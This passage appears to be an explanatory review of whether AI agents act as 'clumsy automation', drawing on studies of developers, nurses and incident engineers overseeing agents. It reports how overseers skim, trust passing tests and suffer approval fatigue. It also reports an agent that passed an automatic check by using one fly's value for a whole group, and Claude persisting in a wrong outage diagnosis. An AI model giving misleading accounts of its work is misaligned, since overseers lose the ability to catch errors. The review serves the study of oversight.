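Researchers have also pooled 18 experiments that compared different degrees of automation. They counted a system as more automated if the computer did more of a given step or took over later steps in the sequence of gathering information, interpreting it, choosing an action and carrying it out. For each experiment, they calculated a rank correlation between the degree of automation and each outcome. This correlation runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no consistent relationship.

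More automation was associated with better performance on the main task while the system was working (an average correlation of 0.51), but with worse performance when it failed and people had to take over (−0.34). Both correlations were stronger (averages of 0.68 and −0.90) in the six experiments that compared systems that only helped people interpret information with systems that also helped them choose what to do.

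The workload results were less clear. The average correlation between automation and people's ratings of their own workload was −0.24, which suggests automation lightened the work somewhat. But of the 12 experiments with such ratings, six linked automation to less workload, four found no relationship and two linked it strongly to more. The published p-value of .056 also seems too low. The reported test statistic (t = −1.284 for 12 experiments) gives a one-tailed p-value of about .11, so the reduction could easily be due to chance.

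Of these results, only the workload ratings are directly relevant to clumsy automation, which adds work while functioning as designed. Performance after a failure depends on other things, such as whether people have kept track of the situation and can still do the job by hand. An autopilot might reduce a pilot's workload from takeoff to landing and still leave the pilot badly prepared when it disconnects. The pooled analysis also did not separate the workload ratings into quiet and busy periods.

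Researchers also disagree about how far the pooled pattern applies outside the laboratory. Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning studied licensed operators in a realistic simulator of a nuclear plant's control room and did not find the expected trade-off between better routine performance and worse performance after a failure. Defenders of the trade-off replied that the study did not properly test what happens when automation fails. Jamieson and Skraaning's doubt is reasonable, since 14 of the 18 pooled experiments used students and only three used experts in realistic simulations. But one simulator study can't rule out the trade-off in other kinds of skilled work.

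## Human oversight of AI systems

Supervising AI agents is a newer skill than flying or giving anesthesia, and researchers have only begun to study it. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out many steps toward a goal with little human direction. A coding agent, for example, can read a company's software, change it, run tests and report back. Human oversight means people monitoring, approving, correcting or stopping what an automated system does. Most of this oversight is interaction work, like programming and checking an FMS. Agents would be clumsy automation if they saved work in calm periods but added more work than they saved in busy ones.

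### When the overseer is busiest

Running several agents at once can create peaks in a developer's workload, because agents that depend on the same system tend to get stuck at the same time. Suppose each of six agents asks the developer a question every half hour, and each answer takes three minutes. The developer then spends 18 minutes of every half hour answering, which is manageable if the questions come one at a time. But if a database that all six agents need goes down, they may all stop and ask at about the same moment. The last agent then waits 15 minutes while the developer answers the others, and in that time the developer can't look at the database.

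Approval requests also add work. Many agents ask a person for permission before taking certain actions. A familiar request takes seconds to judge, but an unfamiliar one can take much longer. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, point out that an approver has to know the agent's goal, its plan, what it has already done and what could go wrong. The software engineer Uwe Friedrichsen, in *AI and the ironies of automation*, describes plans of 50 or 100 lines, sometimes several hundred, which are usually fine but occasionally contain a serious mistake far down the page. An agent that has paused for approval can usually wait, so the request is urgent only if a delay would cause problems.

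When something has failed, delay is harmful, and the overseer also has to work out what happened. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) describes a test in which five cooperating agents had to find the westernmost and easternmost US cities where presidents were born. The agents exchanged 90 messages totaling 7,230 words. Someone trying to stop an agent from deleting files would not have time to read all that.

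### A developer in a service outage

Alex Palcuie, an engineer at the AI company Anthropic who keeps its Claude models running, has used Claude in real outages. In *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, a talk published in 2026, he recommends handing the alert to an agent immediately. By the time the engineer reaches a computer five or ten minutes later, the agent has searched the logs and compared traffic with the previous week. Unlike clumsy automation, this saves work when the engineer is busiest.

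On New Year's Eve, one of Anthropic's models began returning server errors. Claude traced the errors to requests that each contained exactly 22 images and came from about 200 accounts. These belonged to a batch of roughly 4,000 accounts created in the same way, and Claude concluded that this was fraud. Palcuie would have reported an ordinary software bug without calling in the team that handles account abuse.

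Claude was much less reliable at explaining causes. Anthropic's servers store intermediate results so that they don't have to process a whole conversation again for each new word. When they lose these results, they have to redo the work, and requests and errors rise sharply together. Each time this happened, Claude blamed a rise in traffic and suggested adding servers. Palcuie corrected it six or seven times. A written note can prevent this mistake, but Palcuie expects Claude to confuse correlation with causation in other outages, and thinks a new team member would probably believe Claude's explanation.

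So the engineer spends less time searching but has to recheck facts and disprove a wrong diagnosis while the service is down. How much work this adds depends partly on the proposed remedy. If undoing a recent software change is quick and safe, the engineer can try it and see whether the errors stop, but has to check the diagnosis before trying a remedy that is hard to reverse.

Asking a coding agent to write a repair can add work. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed developers about their everyday use of agents. One developer found that agents rarely got back on track after a correction, so the developer had to stop them, rewrite the instructions and start again. Others felt they had to review all the code after every fix, because the agent might have changed something elsewhere. This work would be harder to fit in during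 an outage, though these developers were not describing outages.

A flight management system rejects an instruction in the wrong format, whereas an AI agent accepts a vague request and guesses the rest. This makes instructions quicker to give, but the overseer then has to check the guesses.

Engineers can do some of the instructing in advance. *A Self-Defining Operator for Distributed Applications* (2026) notes that current agents start each incident "cold", while an experienced engineer may recognize a fault from an earlier one. Palcuie wrote a file that explains to Claude how a request travels through Anthropic's systems. This moves some of the work of instructing Claude to a quiet period, as pilots do when they program an approach early. The file is less likely to be wasted than an approach programmed for a guessed runway, because it is useful for many different faults.

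Palcuie's account is one engineer's experience with their employer's product, and it includes no workload measurements. But it shows that an agent can both save and add work during the same outage, so the net effect could be more work or less.

### What the 2026 oversight studies found

Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also worked. The developers described four kinds of oversight: setting limits in advance, planning with the agent, watching it work and reviewing the result. They rarely watched agents live, and most gave the agents small tasks and reviewed the output afterward.

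These interviews show that agents create interaction work, but they don't show that this work peaks at busy times. Developers did much of it before the agent started and could often choose when to do the rest. Longer tasks might require more live monitoring.

The developers also took shortcuts when reviewing. They treated the agent's plan as a record of what it had done, accepted passing tests as proof that the code was correct, skimmed, and trusted the agent in areas they didn't know. Workload probably contributes to this overreliance. One developer said checking every step was not practical when moving fast.

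Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, tested how well people catch an agent's mistakes. They first interviewed 12 regular AI users, then gave 36 people six short Python tasks each. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had an error that the supplied checks caught in two, and had an error that the checks missed in the other two. The researchers had told participants that passing the checks did not guarantee correct code.

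Participants fixed 28 of the 71 hidden errors for which the researchers had results. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they did not fix the error, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. They did at least one check beyond the required ones in 65 of the 71 tasks, but these extra checks produced evidence that could have revealed the error in only 35 of those tasks. In five of those 35, the participant saw the evidence and did not realize what it meant.

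These results show overreliance and poorly aimed checking, not a burst of work. Participants could move on when they were satisfied. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the hidden error and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, which suggests that good oversight would suffer under time pressure. Several people in the earlier interviews said they checked less when rushed.

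Clumsy automation is harder to detect in AI oversight than in a cockpit because overseers can skip the work it adds. A pilot who wants the flight management system to fly a new approach has to enter it, but a developer can accept an AI agent's work without checking it. If busy overseers skip checks, their measured workload may stay level while more errors get through, which a study of workload alone would miss.

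A visible failure may make people more careful, though perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden errors when the previous task had contained a visible error, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came between the two. The second figure comes from only six people, so it is weak evidence.

Passi and Singh observed a computational biology laboratory that was testing agents on ordinary research tasks. One task was to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. The agent should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged across the group. Instead, it used one fly to represent the group. That fly happened to be close to the group average, so the answer passed the automatic check. The team found the problem only when it reviewed the agent's steps.

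The laboratory's lead researcher also described errors that shift every label by one video frame, which happen because Python counts from zero and MATLAB from one. The resulting graph can still look plausible. The researcher checked for errors in this kind of analysis by looking for simple signs, such as whether a walking fly's left and right legs alternated.

These cases show that checking an agent's work can take effort and expertise even when the answer looks right. They don't show extra work at busy times, because the team reviewed the agents' work after the agents had finished. Passi and Singh argue that live monitoring would be harder, since the overseer would have less time to read the same mass of information. Their argument for clumsy automation is plausible, but they did not observe this added difficulty in the laboratory.

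Mitchell and colleagues argue more broadly that overseeing AI gradually makes people worse at overseeing it. When agents repeatedly ask for approval, users stop paying close attention to what they approve, a problem known as approval fatigue. People who delegate their work also get less practice at it, so they become less able to spot mistakes. Mitchell and colleagues add that careless approvals could make future models worse, because developers often train AI models on human feedback.

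Approval fatigue and lost skill are different problems from clumsy automation. Approval fatigue, for example, can occur on a quiet afternoon, when someone approves the hundredth routine request without reading it. The paper comes closest to Wiener's point when it discusses the mental demands of each approval, which would matter most when several decisions were due at once. However, it is a position paper based on other people's research and does not measure those demands. It also cites Dhanorkar and colleagues repeatedly, and Samir Passi is an author of both papers and of the laboratory study, so the three are not fully independent.

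More approval requests may therefore be a poor remedy for missed errors. They add interaction work whenever the agent acts, and they provide little protection if people approve them out of habit. Limiting requests to actions that are damaging or hard to reverse would leave more time for each one, though none of these studies tested this.

### Correct and misleading advice for nurses

David Woods, who helped extend Wiener's idea to medicine, worked with Dane Morey and Mike Rayo to test an AI warning tool on 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses. Each participant reviewed ten past intensive-care cases and rated how worried they were about each patient. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) lists the conditions: no AI help, a prediction of how likely the patient was to need emergency care, notes highlighting relevant data, or both the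 prediction and the notes.

AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025) reports how well ratings separated emergency patients from the others. Performance was 53 to 67 percent better than without AI when the predictions were most correct, and 96 to 120 percent worse when they were most misleading. Adding the highlighted notes to the predictions made little difference, even when the data in the notes did not support the prediction.

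The study measured performance, not workload, and did not compare quiet and busy periods, so it can't show that the tool was clumsy. But it does suggest that keeping a skilled person in charge is not enough to catch bad advice, even on cases the person would judge well alone. A missed emergency could also create a burst of work later, when the patient gets worse, though the study did not follow events that far.

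### Busy work and hard work

In *Ironies of Generative AI*, Simkute, Tankelevitch and colleagues (2024) apply the concept of clumsy automation to AI that writes text and code. They rename it "task-complexity polarization", which they consider more precise, and use the term to mean that automation makes easy tasks easier and hard tasks harder. Lee and Seppelt had already defined clumsy automation in much the same way.

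The new name makes the idea easier to apply to work without distinct quiet and busy periods. A lawyer or programmer may have no equivalent of a flight's cruise and approach, but nearly everyone has easy and hard tasks. The name also makes the idea easier to test, because researchers can give people tasks of different difficulty with and without AI.

The difficulty of a task is separate from how busy a person is when doing it. Reviewing a complicated software change can be hard even with no deadline, while typing in a new runway is easy except in the middle of an approach. Simkute and colleagues use the example of a pilot reprogramming the autopilot during landing, which fits Wiener's idea about timing better than their own about difficulty. The remedies also differ, because moving work to a quieter time helps a busy pilot but not a programmer whose task is equally hard at any hour.

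The reviewed evidence also mixes two claims. Some studies found only that AI helped less with hard tasks, while other findings support the stronger claim that it made hard tasks harder. Programmers using early versions of GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code, had to find subtle errors in long suggestions, and some felt overwhelmed when it offered several at once. Those tools were much less capable than current agents, so which tasks count as hard has probably changed since.

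"Task-complexity polarization" is a useful name for a related problem, but using it for clumsy automation as well would hide the question of when automation adds work.

### How far the cockpit comparison holds

The main reason to doubt the comparison is that much AI-assisted work can wait. An aircraft on approach keeps moving while the pilots type, but a developer can leave an agent's code until the next morning. Friedrichsen concedes that office work rarely has the deadlines of a control room, where operators may have seconds to act, but he argues that pressure to work faster narrows the gap, because companies expect people to check AI output almost as fast as the AI produces it. That pressure is real, but an employer can relax a deadline more easily than a pilot can stop an aircraft. The comparison is strongest for outages, cyberattacks and patient care, where events determine how quickly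 people must act.

Better agents could also reduce people's work during a crisis, or eliminate it by repairing the fault before anyone has to respond. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (2026) describes agents that resolve network faults on their own. They resolved well-understood faults about a hundred times faster than people did, and far fewer incidents needed human attention.

The engineers then deal mainly with new kinds of failure. Suppose a team handles 80 simple incidents that take half an hour each and 20 hard ones that take three hours each, for a total of 100 hours. If agents resolve all the simple incidents and an engineer spends six minutes checking each one, the total falls to 68 hours. The agents have handled 80 percent of the incidents but removed only 32 percent of the work. *The Last Human Gate* (2026) makes the same general point and also counts rework and system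 upkeep.

In this example, the average incident that reaches an engineer now takes three hours instead of one, but no incident has become harder. The agents have saved work on simple incidents, where engineers needed the least help, without adding any at the busiest moments, so they meet only half of the definition of clumsy automation. They would meet the other half if engineers also had to correct the agents during hard incidents. Peak workload could also rise if the company cut the team because total work had fallen, as the shipowners did in Lee and Seppelt's example. Engineers who no longer handle simple incidents may also be out of practice when a hard one arrives, but that is a problem Bainbridge described, separate from Wiener's clumsy automation.

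Two pilots supervise one aircraft, while a developer can start another agent whenever there is a spare moment. This makes it more likely that several agents will need help at once, which strengthens the comparison with cockpit automation. But the developer may also fill the quiet periods with more work, which weakens it. Supervision would then be demanding all day, whereas clumsy automation in Wiener's sense adds work at the busiest moments. One respondent to a survey in *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026) wrote, "I do more, but my brain gets much more tired".

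### Workload during incidents

No published study seems to have compared how hard people work during live incidents and quiet periods, with and without an AI agent. *Human-in-the-Loop Runbook Improvement with Agentic Support Automation* (2025) describes a similar setting, in which AI agents were added to an incident support workflow that had no automation before. The agents follow procedures that people have described and gather information that was previously laborious to collect. The paper credits the tool mainly with working much faster than people, which doesn't show how hard the people worked.

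The closest thing to a measurement of clumsy automation comes from Meta, and it suggests the opposite effect. *DrP* (2025) describes the company's platform for automated investigations. Its developers counted the steps an on-call engineer needed with and without the platform. It cut the number to a quarter in the simplest investigations and to a twentieth in the most complex, so it helped most when there was the most work. However, the engineer still had to read the results, and a step count does not show how long that takes or what happens when the results are wrong.

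In *Integrating Large Language Models into Security Incident Response*, Kramer, Rosique and colleagues (2025) at Google had security analysts summarize past incidents, either from scratch or by editing an AI draft. Editing took 250 seconds on average and writing from scratch took 310, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = .208). Of the 13 analysts who answered a survey, seven found writing from scratch more mentally demanding and four found working with the AI more demanding. Any relief would come after the incident, when the pressure is lower. The study used an old model, Gemini 1.5 Flash.

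Studies of ordinary programming give mixed results. In *The AI Era's Lines of Code?*, 51 percent of technical users said that agents had lowered their mental load and 31 percent said the opposite. Like Wiener's surveys of pilots, these figures don't distinguish busy periods from quiet ones. *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026) used reaction times to estimate workload while programmers read code and then took a quiz. Those who had AI help while reading had a higher workload, even during the quiz, when they no longer had the AI. If the same happened at work, using AI in a quiet period could leave people with less capacity for whatever came next, but the experiment compared stages of a task, not quiet and busy periods.

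There is even less evidence from hospitals. *Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work*, a review of published research, found 13 reports on systems that met its criteria for AI agents. Only two of the reports evaluated nurses and AI working together in live care, and the evidence did not establish that agents reduced nurses' workload over a complete episode of care.
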